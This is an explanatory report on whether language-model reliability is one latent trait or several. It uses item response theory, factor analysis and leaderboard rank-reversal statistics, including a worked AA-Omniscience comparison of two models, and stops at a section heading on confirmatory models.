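# Is the reliability of language models one trait or several? What latent-trait tests and leaderboard rank reversals show

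## What it means to call reliability one trait

The reliability of a language model is how far people can depend on its behaviour. Users want it to make true statements, reason soundly about hard problems and indicate when it does not know something. Developers and regulators also want it to refuse dangerous requests. Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by their scores on standard sets of questions (benchmarks), often combine such qualities into one number. Treating the top model as better in every respect assumes that a single property underlies all the scores. Psychometrics, the science of inferring hidden traits from test responses, has studied the same problem in people for more than a century, beginning with whether exam results reflected one intelligence or several.

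The testing company Artificial Analysis ran two models from the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on AA-Omniscience v1.1, a set of 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Both got 46 on the main measure, the Net Score. This is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports that Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, which means it got about 22% wrong. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Argon got 48% right, so it got about 2% wrong.

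| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 48% |
| Wrong answers | about 22% | about 2% |
| Partial answer or none | about 10% | about 50% |
| Net Score | 46 | 46 |

Whether Fable 5.1 or Argon is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right answer does. If that ratio is *c*, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22*c* and Argon scores 48 − 2*c*. The two are equal at *c* = 1, the value built into the Net Score. Someone looking for ideas to check later might set *c* well below 1 and prefer Fable 5.1. For a pharmacist who sets *c* at 10, Fable 5.1 scores −152 and Argon scores 28.

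### What the tests score

Factuality is the share of a model's factual answers that are true. A grader scores it by comparing only the answers the model gave with a reference. Excluding partial answers, about 76% of Fable 5.1's answers were true, compared with about 96% of Argon's. Fable 5.1 scores higher on accuracy, the share of *all* questions a model gets right, which depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to answer.

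A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, either because it does not know the answer or because the question has none. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) measures abstention alongside recall, on the grounds that a test of correctness alone misses it. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. The rate is 4% for Argon and, by the figures above, about 69% for Fable 5.1, so when Fable 5.1 did not give a fully correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one. The rate means little on its own, since a model that abstained on every question would get the best possible rate, 0%.

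Refusal is declining a request because the model, or the company behind it, judges the request harmful or forbidden. A model should abstain when it cannot recall the year of an obscure court ruling, but it should refuse to help someone culture a pathogen even if it could answer correctly. Abstention and refusal can look identical on the screen, and Artificial Analysis' leaderboard page uses "refused" for what this report calls abstention. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

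Reasoning is performance on problems that need several steps of inference, such as those in mathematics and science. Benchmarks do not always separate it from knowledge, but HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. Artificial Analysis scores HLE-Diamond by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing cannot lower a score. A model that leaves questions unanswered when it is unsure can therefore lose points on HLE-Diamond, while the same caution protects its score on AA-Omniscience. If two models rank differently on the two tests, the scoring rules may be part of the reason.

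### From answers to a latent trait

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. Testing every model on every item produces a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for pass or fail. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah, Africa and colleagues (2026) built one for 192 models and more than 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks.

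An analyst must first decide what counts as a pass. The grader for AA-Omniscience sorts responses into four classes (correct, incorrect, partial answer, not attempted), which an analyst could convert to ones and zeros in at least two defensible ways. If only a correct answer passes, Fable 5.1 passes 68% of items and Argon 48%. If every response except an incorrect one passes, Fable 5.1 passes 78% and Argon 98%. The same responses therefore yield two matrices with opposite rankings. The trait an analyst recovers depends partly on this choice, though how much such a reversal proves is a separate question.

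A latent trait is an unobserved quantity that differs between models and that analysts estimate from the models' responses. They estimate it because a test score is not the same as the capability people care about. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, although a model may have seen the questions in training, or the answer key may be wrong. A user wants to know whether a model can do mathematics, and mathematics tests vary in how well their scores indicate that.

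Item response theory (IRT) links trait and responses with a formula. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's level on the trait is θ (theta). The trait has no natural unit, so analysts usually set the average across the tested models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. The older, simpler Rasch model fixes a at 1 for all items.

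Suppose an item has difficulty b = 0.5 and discrimination a = 1.5, and a model has θ = 1.5. Then a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.223) ≈ 0.82, so the model should pass about 82% of items like this one. A model with θ = −0.5 should pass about 18%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the two chances would be 62% and 38%, and the item would be much less useful for distinguishing the two models. An item that every model passes can't be used to distinguish them at all.

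The formula gives each model one θ for the whole test, so a model with a higher θ has a better chance on *every* item whose discrimination is positive, whether the item concerns tax law or an unanswerable question. The standard version also assumes that θ accounts for all the association between items. Among models with the same θ, passing one item should therefore not make passing another more or less likely. If models with the same θ nevertheless split into those that abstain well throughout and those that guess throughout, one trait is not enough to describe them.

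### Factors and loadings

Many studies have only total scores on whole benchmarks, not item-by-item results. For these, psychometricians use a simpler equation:

score = loading × trait + remainder.

A factor is a latent trait that an analyst infers from the correlations between scores, and a loading is how strongly one score depends on that trait. The remainder of the score reflects everything else, including chance and whatever is specific to that benchmark. If score and trait are both measured in standard deviations, a loading of 0.8 means that a model one standard deviation above average on the trait should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the benchmark. The trait then accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in that score. If a second benchmark has a loading of 0.7 on the same trait and the remainders are unrelated, scores on the two benchmarks should correlate at 0.8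 × 0.7 = 0.56. Factor analysis works backwards from a table of correlations to the loadings that would best reproduce it.

A loading can be negative. For example, a strictness trait would raise scores on a benchmark that gives credit for refusing harmful requests, and lower them on one that gives credit for answering harmless requests that sound alarming.

Researchers have to name the factor themselves, because the mathematics does not supply a name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their own labels summarise patterns of loadings and could use more validation. Kearns makes the more worrying point that the dominant factor in language-model scores may largely be a proxy for model size. Developers choose a model's size and already know it, and a factor that tracks size need not be a capability in any useful sense.

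### The rival hypotheses

Applied to factuality, abstention and reasoning, these tools allow four accounts of what lies behind the scores.

- There is one trait. A model has a single level of reliability, and all three kinds of score reflect it. Once an analyst has allowed for that level, only chance and the quirks of particular tests remain.
- There are several correlated traits. Factuality, abstention and reasoning each have a trait of their own, but models that are high on one tend to be high on the others, perhaps because the same companies put more money and care into all of them. A reasoning score is then useful but fallible evidence about factuality.
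- There is one general trait plus narrower ones. Every score draws on the general trait, and some groups of scores share something further. Tests of abstention, for instance, might share a leaning towards caution that is independent of general ability. The equation gains a term: score = loading × general trait + loading × narrower trait + remainder.
- The traits are unrelated. Knowing how well a model reasons would then be no help in predicting whether it makes up an answer when it does not know.

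The accounts in this list overlap. Correlated traits become harder to distinguish from a single trait as their correlation approaches 1, and from unrelated traits as it approaches 0. A general trait could also explain why narrower traits correlate at all. In practice, the question is often how strongly each pair of traits correlates. Reasoning and factual knowledge might correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with abstention. Fable 5.1 and Argon can't settle this, because they are only two models and every account except the first is easily compatible with a pair like them. Even the first might be compatible if the apparent conflict comes from how the test scores abstentions.

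### A trait measure and an index

All four hypotheses concern scores that *reflect* a trait, meaning that the trait causes the scores, as a room's temperature causes the readings on several thermometers. The scores should therefore agree with one another, and removing one leaves the others measuring the same trait a little less precisely.

To build an index, by contrast, someone chooses several desirable qualities, gives each a weight and adds them up. A ranking of cities by quality of life may combine clean air with low rents. Nobody supposes that one hidden property produces both, and the ranking can be useful even if cities with cleaner air tend to have higher rents. But dropping rents from the index would change what the ranking measures.

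Artificial Analysis's best-known number, its Intelligence Index, is of this second kind, at least in its construction. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a "composite measure" of capabilities and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. In the general category, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Fable 5.1 would therefore get about 8.4 of the 15 available points and Argon 9.6, although their Net Scores are equal. For Fable 5.1 to come out ahead, accuracy would need a little more than three times the weight of non-hallucination instead of twice. The choice of ratio depends on how much the people who set the weights mind a wrong answer, since no fact about the two models makes one ratio correct.

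Trade-offs between the components are no objection to an index, and they are less direct evidence against a single trait than they may appear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy and gains in privacy reduced fairness. These findings concern what happens when developers alter a model, whereas a factor analysis compares different models. Safety training could slightly reduce every model's accuracy while the best-resourced companies still produced models that led on both safety and accuracy.

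### Two senses of "reliability"

Psychometricians use "reliability" in a different sense, to mean the consistency of a measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable in this sense because it gives the same answer every time. For tests of language models, "score precision" is a less confusing name for how little a score would change if someone repeated the test. Changes in prompt wording, randomness in the model's output, disagreement among graders and the choice of questions all reduce score precision. A benchmark score can be very precise even when the model is unreliable, for example when the benchmark measures how often the model invents things.

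Test noise almost certainly doesn't explain the contrast in the opening pair. With 3,000 questions, the choice of questions gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, far smaller than the 20-point gap. The Net Score, on which Fable 5.1 and Argon tie at 46, is also very precise. Artificial Analysis compared Net Scores on its public and private questions across 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991. But each set of questions mixes knowledge with willingness to guess in much the same way, so the two sets can agree almost perfectly on the total whether one trait lies behind it or two.

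## What a rank reversal can and cannot prove

A rank reversal occurs when model A beats model B on one measure and loses to it on another. For example, Fable 5.1 and Argon trade places when an analyst changes which AA-Omniscience responses count as a pass. To decide whether such a reversal proves that models have more than one kind of reliability, we need a short argument about expected scores and an estimate of how much of the reversal is luck.

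### Why a single trait fixes the order

Suppose that one trait θ determines a model's chance of passing each item, and that this chance, Pᵢ(θ), rises with θ for every item i. If model A has more of the trait than model B, Pᵢ(θ_A) is greater than Pᵢ(θ_B) on every item. A model's expected score on a set of n items is its average score over endless repetitions of the test, which equals the mean of its chances on those items. A's expected lead is therefore

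(1/n) × Σ [Pᵢ(θ_A) − Pᵢ(θ_B)].

Every term in the sum is positive, so the lead is positive whichever items the set contains and however they are weighted, as long as the weights are positive. If one trait determines scores on two benchmarks in this way, the model with the higher level of that trait has the higher expected score on both.

Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, define monotone homogeneity as the combination of a single trait, chances of passing each item that never fall as the trait rises, and independence between items at a given trait level. The proof above does not need independence. With independence, the chance of reaching any given total also never falls as the trait rises, a stronger result that *Microstate Response Model* (2026) describes as stochastic ordering. So A is at least as likely as B to pass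 300 or more of 500 items, and the same holds for any other threshold.

Tests can still disagree under one trait. For instance, items can swap places in difficulty. Suppose item X has discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 0, and item Y has discrimination 2 and difficulty 0.5. A model at θ = −1 passes X 38% of the time and Y 5% of the time, while a model at θ = 2 passes X 73% of the time and Y 95%. X is easier for the weaker model and Y for the stronger one, but the stronger model does better on both. As Myszkowski (2020) explains in a study of a matrix-reasoning test, test-takers can be ordered by score if the chance of passing each item rises with the trait. Ordering the items by difficulty also requires assuming that their curves do not cross.

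The mix of easy and hard questions can also change the size of a lead. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that do about equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones, so they nearly tie on a benchmark of mostly easy questions. The order could flip only if the weaker model were better at some level of difficulty, and the one-trait formula that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty rules this out. A true flip caused by a new mix of questions would therefore be evidence against the formula.

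Without the requirement that the chance of passing each item rises with the trait, "one trait" would exclude almost nothing. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) gives the example of two items, one on mathematics and one on reading comprehension, that measure very different traits. An analyst could still place all test-takers on a single line, starting with those who pass neither item, then those who pass only mathematics, then both, then only reading. Position on this line would predict every response perfectly, but the chance of passing the mathematics item would rise and then fall along it, and the position would have no useful meaning.

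Some capability benchmarks seem to roughly meet the requirement. *Zipbench* (2026) plots the success rates of 20 models against item difficulty on each of four benchmarks, and apart from noise, the stronger models solve what the weaker ones solve and more. The proof covers scores that add up passes, but it does not automatically extend to scores that penalize wrong answers or to calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

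### What can cause a true reversal

If the expected scores of two models reverse, at least one premise of the proof is false. The most obvious explanation is a second trait. Suppose model A has a reasoning level of 1 and a caution level of 0, model B has the opposite levels, and all items have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. On items that depend only on reasoning, A passes 73% and B passes 50%. On items that depend only on caution, A passes 50% and B passes 73%.

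But a single trait can produce reversals if it raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on another, as strictness might. If strictness has a loading of 0.8 on a benchmark of refusing harmful requests and −0.7 on one of answering harmless requests, the scores correlate at −0.56. Every pair of models would switch order between the two benchmarks if strictness alone determined the scores. These reversals disappear if the analyst instead records the share of harmless requests that each model refuses, because both scores then rise with strictness.

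A single trait can therefore produce total agreement or total disagreement in expected scores, but not partial disagreement, where some pairs of models reverse and others do not. A trait that raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on the other is also not much use for deciding which model is more reliable.

A third benchmark makes the opposite-ends explanation testable. If one factor lies behind all three, the correlations between them are λ₁λ₂, λ₁λ₃ and λ₂λ₃, where each λ is a benchmark's loading on that factor. The product of these correlations is (λ₁λ₂λ₃)², which cannot be negative, so either none or two of the correlations can be negative, but not one or three.

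A third model can also rule out a single trait. Willingness to answer could alone explain the reversal between Fable 5.1 and Argon, by raising the strict score (only correct answers pass) and lowering the lenient one (everything except an incorrect answer passes). But a hypothetical model that gets 40% right and 30% wrong would have a strict score of 40%, against Argon's 48%, and a lenient score of 70%, against Argon's 98%. A single trait would have to move the two scores in opposite directions to explain the reversal and in the same direction to explain why this model trails Argon on both, so no single trait fits all three models.

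A reversal can also come from items that work differently for different models. If one developer's models saw certain questions in training, they will pass those questions more often than other models with the same trait level. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for it in five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. They kept the half of each benchmark on which family mattered least after adjusting for ability, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose the items using models from one half of the uploaders and ranked models from the other half. For comparison, they ranked the models on 1,000 random halves with the same mix.

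Overall rankings hardly changed. Only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed. But among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% reversed on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11–25% on a typical random half. On the fifth, WinoGrande, just as many pairs reversed on the random halves. No family gained consistently, so the study does not identify a family whose scores are inflated everywhere.

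DIF and a second trait are hard to tell apart because an item that favours one model family behaves mathematically like an item that loads on an extra trait the family has more of. Zheng and Yang note that some of what they classify as family effects may be unmeasured capabilities. The extra quantity should count as a trait if it is a capability worth measuring, such as knowledge of Chinese law, but not if it is the result of having seen the answer key.

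### How often chance reverses two models

Leaderboards publish observed scores, which differ from expected scores by chance. Take two models with a true accuracy of about 70% and a test of 500 questions. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. If the models answer separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.9 points. A true lead of 2 points is then only 0.69 standard errors, and a normal distribution puts the chance of a reversed result at about 25%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the test would need about 2,800 questions.

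Two leaderboards that measure the same thing will disagree even more often than that. They disagree when one ranks the better model ahead and the other ranks it behind, which happens with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 37%. For models this close, a reversal between two 500-question benchmarks is very weak evidence of a second trait.

Most benchmarks give every model the same questions, which makes the difference between two scores less noisy because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. In the example, the standard error of the difference therefore falls from 2.9 points to about 2, and the chance that a 2-point lead reverses falls to about one in six. Wang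 also distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. The second kind was typically larger in the paired comparisons, and averaging repeated answers reduces it.

Single items are even noisier. If A passes an item 70% of the time and B passes it 60% of the time, and each gets one attempt, B will pass and A will fail in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of cases. Sun and colleagues ranked models by overall success on 25 benchmarks and counted how often the better model of a pair did worse on an individual item. The rate ranged from 4% on a mathematics competition to 26% on a medical exam. These figures mix real inversions with chance ones, and some of the benchmarks had only one attempt per item, so they don't by themselves rule out a single trait.

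The size of the error also depends on what an analyst treats as the sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted all 570,000 combinations of question and wording as independent observations, they could clearly distinguish the models. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the error was wider and the ranks overlapped, so that three models could each have been fourth. The narrower error is enough for a claim about these particular questions, but a claim about a trait extends beyond them and needs the wider error.

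### The winner's curse

The model in first place on a leaderboard is usually there through both ability and luck, so its score probably overstates its ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random with replacement and ranked the 173 entries on each draw. They then calculated how far each draw's winner exceeded its own score on the full set. The average excess, scaled to the size of the full test, is the correction to the top score.

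The corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The largest was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered each score by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

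Xu and colleagues also calculated an 80% rank interval for each model, the range of positions it occupied across the redrawn tests after leaving out the extremes. The interval ran from 1st to 6th for the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, where 13 entries formed a leading group whose order could not be determined from the test. The leading group included more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. To check the correction, they ranked models on one half of each benchmark and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They warn that it may overcorrect when real differences are about as large as the noise.

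A model that tops one leaderboard should therefore often rank lower on the next, even if both measure the same trait. Picking striking reversals from a large set of leaderboards makes the problem worse. Some rankings are still clear. In *TraceDance* (2026), a set of 107 agent benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of resamples, with a lead of 4.2 points. The next four models ranged from 2nd to 5th.

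Leaderboards based on people's votes can be just as fragile at the top. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed which model ranked first by flipping three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 from Chatbot Arena, although 30 random changes barely affected the overall order. Such leaderboards also assume a single trait, because their standard formula sets the chance that model i beats model j to σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), with one θ per model. The resulting ranking therefore cannot be evidence that one trait is enough.

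### Changing the mix of tasks

Some reversals come from how scores are averaged. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined leaderboards for agents, which are models combined with tools and control software. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, takes unequal numbers of tasks from 12 code repositories. When Huang weighted the repositories equally, one of the two leading entries fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, behind an entry that fell from 78.8% to 78.0%. The 95% intervals around the two new scores were each about 15 points wide.

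Huang then compared all 45 pairs among the top ten, requiring a lead of at least 2 points and a 95% interval that excluded zero. Five pairs had a stable order, one depended on the weighting, and 39 were unresolved. With a stricter correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner. The 39 unresolved pairs should not be counted as reversals or as ties.

Huang also asked how much weight an analyst would have to shift between repositories to erase an agent's lead. If the agent leads in every repository, no shift is enough. By the monotonicity argument, a single trait would give the better agent a higher expected score in every repository. Reweighting can reverse the expected ranking only if the other agent is truly better in at least one. But with few tasks per repository, an agent can easily seem better in one by luck.

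A ranking can also depend on who judges success. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first among four agents, while labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first. Both rankings use the same runs, so the disagreement cannot show that the agents differ on two traits. It may arise only because the judge makes different mistakes on different agents.

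### How many reversals two traits should produce

Suppose now that there really are two traits, that both follow a normal distribution across models, and that they correlate at ρ. Pick two models at random. Their differences on the two traits are also normal, with mean 0 and correlation ρ. In standard units, the differences are

D₁ = U and D₂ = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) V,

where U and V are independent standard normal variables. The point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The line where D₁ changes sign and the line where D₂ changes sign cross there at an angle of arccos(ρ), measured in radians. The differences have opposite signs in two wedges of that angle, out of a full circle of 2π. The share of pairs that reverse is therefore

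2 arccos(ρ) / 2π = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation between the traits | Share of pairs that reverse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.65 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 100% |

Even when two traits correlate at 0.9, they rank one pair of models in seven in opposite orders. A high correlation therefore allows many reversals, and someone choosing between two particular models may care more about the reversals than the correlation.

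The formula also applies to observed scores, but the share of reversals then can't distinguish a second trait from noise. If one trait accounts for 90% of the variance in each of two benchmarks and the rest is noise, the scores correlate at 0.9 and 14% of pairs of models reverse. Two distinct traits that correlate at 0.9, measured without noise, also produce 14% reversals. The share also depends on which models are in the sample. Adding a few very weak models usually raises the correlation and lowers the share of reversals, without making the order of the leading models any clearer.

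### Comparing reversals with a one-trait simulation

To test whether there are more reversals than chance would produce, an analyst can simulate scores under the assumption that reliability is a single trait.

1. Fit a one-trait model to the response matrix for both benchmarks together, which gives a trait level for each model and a difficulty and discrimination for each item.
2. Calculate each model's chance of passing each item, and draw a random pass or fail from it. The result is an artificial response matrix with the same models and items.
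3. Score both benchmarks in the artificial matrix and count the pairs of models that reverse.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and see where the real count falls among the simulated ones.

The p-value is (1 + the number of simulations with at least as many reversals as the real data) / (1 + the number of simulations). Zheng and Yang use the same formula for their random halves. Statisticians call the method posterior predictive checking when they also vary the fitted values to reflect uncertainty about them. *Hierarchical Latent Space Item Response Model for Analyzing Mental Health Vulnerability* (2026) applies this method to questionnaires from South Korean schoolchildren. Xu and colleagues generated 100 artificial versions of SWE-bench Verified from a fitted model with one ability per entry, but used them to test their correction rather than to count traits.

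Suppose 20 models take two benchmarks, giving 190 pairs of models. The simulations typically produce 18 reversals and never more than 35, but the real data have 52. The p-value is 1/1,001, so one trait plus chance explains the data poorly. The counts also give a rough estimate of how distinct the traits are. By the formula for reversed pairs, 52 reversals imply a correlation of 0.65 between the observed scores, and 18 imply 0.96, the highest correlation possible with this much noise. Dividing 0.65 by 0.96 gives a correlation of about 0.68 between the traits themselves.

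The result depends on how realistic the simulated noise is. If several items share a passage of text, or a grader misreads one model's style throughout, real scores vary more than independent draws do, and the simulation will produce too few reversals. A fitted model that forces every discrimination to be positive will also fail when one trait has opposite effects on the two benchmarks. An excess of reversals shows that the fitted model is missing something, but it takes further work to find out whether that is a second trait, DIF or shared errors.

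### Why agreement does not prove one trait

A lack of reversals is only limited evidence that reliability is one trait. If model A is higher than model B on *every* trait, and no trait lowers the chance of passing any item, A has the higher expected score on every benchmark, however many traits there are. This could easily happen when a well-funded developer improves everything at once. A small sample of models may also show no reversals. If two traits correlate at 0.65, a randomly chosen pair of models will have the same order on both 73% of the time.

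Two benchmarks will also rank models similarly if they combine several traits in the same proportions, as the public and private halves of AA-Omniscience probably do. Rankings can reveal separate traits only if the benchmarks weight those traits differently and the sample includes models that are strong on one trait and weak on another.

Other common signs of a single trait have the same weakness. Ellis and Sijtsma describe a test of ten items, five of which depend on one trait and five on another, unrelated trait. The test still passes two standard checks for a single trait, because no two items correlate negatively and the chance of passing each item never falls as the score on the other nine rises.

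One way to look for a second trait is to compare test-takers whose combined level on the two traits is about the same. Within such a group, anyone with more of one trait must have less of the other, so items that measure different traits tend to correlate negatively. Under monotone homogeneity, these negative correlations can arise only by chance. Ellis, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2025), in *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT*, study ways of combining these comparisons across pairs of items into one test. Such a test can detect a second trait even when no two models have changed places.

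## How to test whether one trait is enough

Analysts need a longer procedure to find out whether an excess of reversals comes from a second trait and how closely that trait correlates with the first. The procedure starts with the correlations between scores and ends with predictions of held-out responses.

### Correlations

An analyst takes the scores of the same models on several tests and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. Suppose that two reasoning tests correlate at 0.8, two abstention tests correlate at 0.7, and each reasoning test correlates with each abstention test at *c*. The case for a single trait is much weaker if *c* is 0.1 than if it is 0.6.

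The remainder in every score makes traits look less closely related than they are. If the reasoning tests share only the reasoning trait, and the abstention tests share only the abstention trait, a division corrects for the remainders:

correlation between the traits = *c* / √(0.8 × 0.7).

The result is 0.13 when *c* = 0.1 and 0.80 when *c* = 0.6. According to the formula for reversed pairs, about one in five pairs of models still switch order between two traits that correlate at 0.80.

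The correction is wrong if the tests share something besides the trait they measure. If the same judge model grades both abstention tests, part of the 0.7 comes from the judge, and the division understates the correlation between the traits.

Differences in difficulty distort correlations between single items. If half of the models pass one item and 95% pass another, the ordinary correlation between the items cannot exceed 0.23, even if one trait determines both results. As a result, items seem to group by difficulty. Psychometricians usually use tetrachoric correlations instead, which estimate the correlation between the continuous tendencies behind the passes and fails. These estimates become unstable when almost every model passes an item.

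### Eigenvalues

Eigenvalues summarise a table of correlations between tests. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the tests can have when scores are in standard units and the squared weights add up to 1. The second is the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. If four tests were uncorrelated, all four eigenvalues would be 1.

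In the four-test example, two eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the value of *c*. The other two are

1.75 ± √(0.05² + 4*c*²).

| | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1.96, 1.54, 0.30, 0.20 | 2.95, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Eigenvalues of the shared variance only | 1.72, 1.28, 0, 0 | 2.70, 0.30, 0, 0 |
| Correlation between the traits | 0.13 | 0.80 |

An old rule of thumb counts one trait for each eigenvalue above 1. It gives two traits when *c* is 0.1 but wrongly gives one when *c* is 0.6. If a single trait lay behind all four tests, the product of the two within-trait correlations would equal the product of two cross-correlations, but the first product is 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) and the second is 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6).

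The rule fails because ordinary eigenvalues mix the variance the tests share with the variance specific to each test. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) distinguishes counting principal components, which summarise all the variance, from counting factors, which account only for the shared part. To count factors, the analyst replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table with each test's shared variance, here 0.8 for the reasoning tests and 0.7 for the abstention tests. Exactly two eigenvalues are then above zero for either value of *c*. In real data, chance makes all the eigenvalues differ from zero, so the analyst needs to know how large an eigenvalue chance can produce.

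### Horn's parallel analysis

Horn proposed a way to decide how many factors to keep in 1965. The analyst generates many artificial datasets with as many models and tests as the real one but no correlations between the tests, and calculates the eigenvalues of each. As *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes it, the analyst keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues in the artificial data. The analyst then compares the second eigenvalue with the artificial second eigenvalues in the same way, and continues until a factor fails. Horn used the mean, which is more lenient than the 95th percentile.

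In random data for 134 models and four unrelated tests, the first two eigenvalues average roughly 1.2 and 1.05. Horn's method therefore keeps two factors when *c* is 0.1. When *c* is 0.6, the method keeps only one factor with ordinary eigenvalues, because the second eigenvalue, 0.55, is well below 1.05. The version based on shared variance would probably keep both, because random data usually give a second eigenvalue well below 0.30. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses this version on safety benchmarks.

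A strong first trait can hide a weaker one. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) discusses this "shadowing effect" and a second limitation, which is that the method misses any factor whose signal is below a hard-to-specify threshold. Both problems matter for language models, whose scores often have one very large factor.

Overestimates of the number of traits are also common. *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites a comparison of five methods by Zwick and Velicer, in which Horn's method was consistently accurate but about 65% of its errors were overestimates. One cause is noise that several items share. A popular version of Horn's method creates the artificial data by shuffling each column of the response matrix separately, which destroys every correlation, including those that come from a shared passage of text. *Permutation methods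 for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) points out that the shuffled data are then the wrong baseline. Real data with correlated noise will exceed it even without a further trait.

Analysts can avoid counting some false traits by restricting how they shuffle responses. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines results from two collections of models and shuffles responses only within each collection. The shuffled data therefore keep any correlation that arises because one collection has stronger models than the other, so that correlation does not count as a trait.

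Sample size matters most. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) tested Horn's method on simulated data under 36 conditions at each of three sample sizes. With 1,000 respondents, the method found the right number of components at least 95% of the time in all 36 conditions. It reached that rate in 31 conditions with 250 respondents and in only 14 with 100. Few studies of language models include 250 independent models.

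### Exploratory factor analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst chooses the number of factors but does not specify in advance which tests belong together. The analysis then estimates the loading of every test on every factor. For *c* = 0.6, in a two-factor analysis that allows the factors to correlate, the reasoning tests load at 0.89 on one factor, the abstention tests load at 0.84 on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.80.

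If the analyst requires uncorrelated factors, the same data can give a solution in which all four tests load strongly on one factor, at 0.86 for reasoning and 0.79 for abstention. On the other factor, reasoning loads at 0.26 and abstention at −0.28. This looks like a general ability plus a trade-off between reasoning and caution, but it reproduces exactly the same correlations as before. Infinitely many solutions do, and software picks one by a rule for making the loadings simple ("rotation"). The data give some support for the number of factors, but the description of the factors depends on the rule.

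Analysts should normally allow factors to correlate, because the question is how closely factuality, abstention and reasoning are related, and requiring uncorrelated factors would assume part of the answer.

### Confirmatory models and their fit
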